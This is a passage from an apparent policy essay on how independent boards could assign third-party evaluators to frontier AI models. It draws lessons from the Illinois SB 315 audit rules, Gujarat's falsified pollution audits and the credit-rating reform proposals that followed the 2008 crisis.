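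Laws can instead require developers to be audited without specifying the auditor. Section 10(d) of Illinois SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. Another provision requires them to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer subject to these rules can't avoid an audit, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

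Gujarat's old system shows the weakness of a duty like this. The law there already required audits, made auditors renew their certification every two years, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors risked losing their certification if they filed false reports, but they still falsified more than a quarter of readings, because the plants chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked their work.

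### An independent board

A board separate from government and developers could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to models. US politicians proposed a similar board for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. Rating agencies had given excellent ratings to complex bonds backed by risky mortgages, and the companies that issued the bonds chose and paid the agencies. Representative Brad Sherman compared this arrangement to a baseball game in which "the home team selects the umpire", according to The Nation's *Is Credit Rating Agency Reform Being Lost in the SEC Shuffle?*.

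Senator Al Franken proposed that a board under the US Securities and Exchange Commission should choose which credit rating agency gives each new financial product its initial rating. HousingWire described the choice as random. Three years later, MPR News' *Franken wants board to monitor credit ratings firms* (2013) described a board that would send business to the agencies with the most accurate records. Random assignment gives agencies no reason to please anyone, but also no reason to work hard. Rewarding accuracy gives them a reason to do good work if the board can measure accuracy. That is easier for bond ratings, which can be checked against defaults, than for AI evaluations.

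Congress weakened the proposal after opposition in the Senate and from the Obama administration. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea and then create an assignment system unless it decided an alternative would serve the public better. SEC staff published their study in December 2012 and, according to the law firm Orrick, recommended a roundtable as the next step. The title page of the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) notes that the Commission had expressed no view. The rating industry opposed the plan. About a decade later, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee were still drafting a bill, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, to create such a board.

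The history suggests that a vague duty to find an equally good alternative can delay a reform indefinitely. Even a working system can be partly reversed, as happened in 2019, when large Italian municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

A board for AI evaluators would need money that developers couldn't withdraw after a critical report. It could use the pooled industry funding that Miles Brundage has suggested and pay fixed fees, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The board could also become biased, particularly if its members hoped to work for a developer later, so they too would need a waiting period before taking such a job.

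Developers would probably ask for the right to reject evaluators on security grounds. In such a small field, even a few unexplained rejections could give them back most of their control over who gets access. Suppose evaluators A to E qualify for three slots. A random draw among them has an expected public value of 24. If the developer can reject two evaluators without giving a reason, it can remove A and B, which guarantees the slots to C, D and E and lowers the total to 21. Developers should therefore have to give a security reason for each rejection, which the board can check and overrule.

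Without a law, a board can assign only the slots that developers offer it. A developer could start by letting the board fill one slot at each release and choosing the other evaluators itself. If the board's evaluator kept reporting serious problems that the others left out, despite having the same access and task, that would be evidence that the developer was choosing lenient evaluators or that the evaluators it chose were softening their reports.
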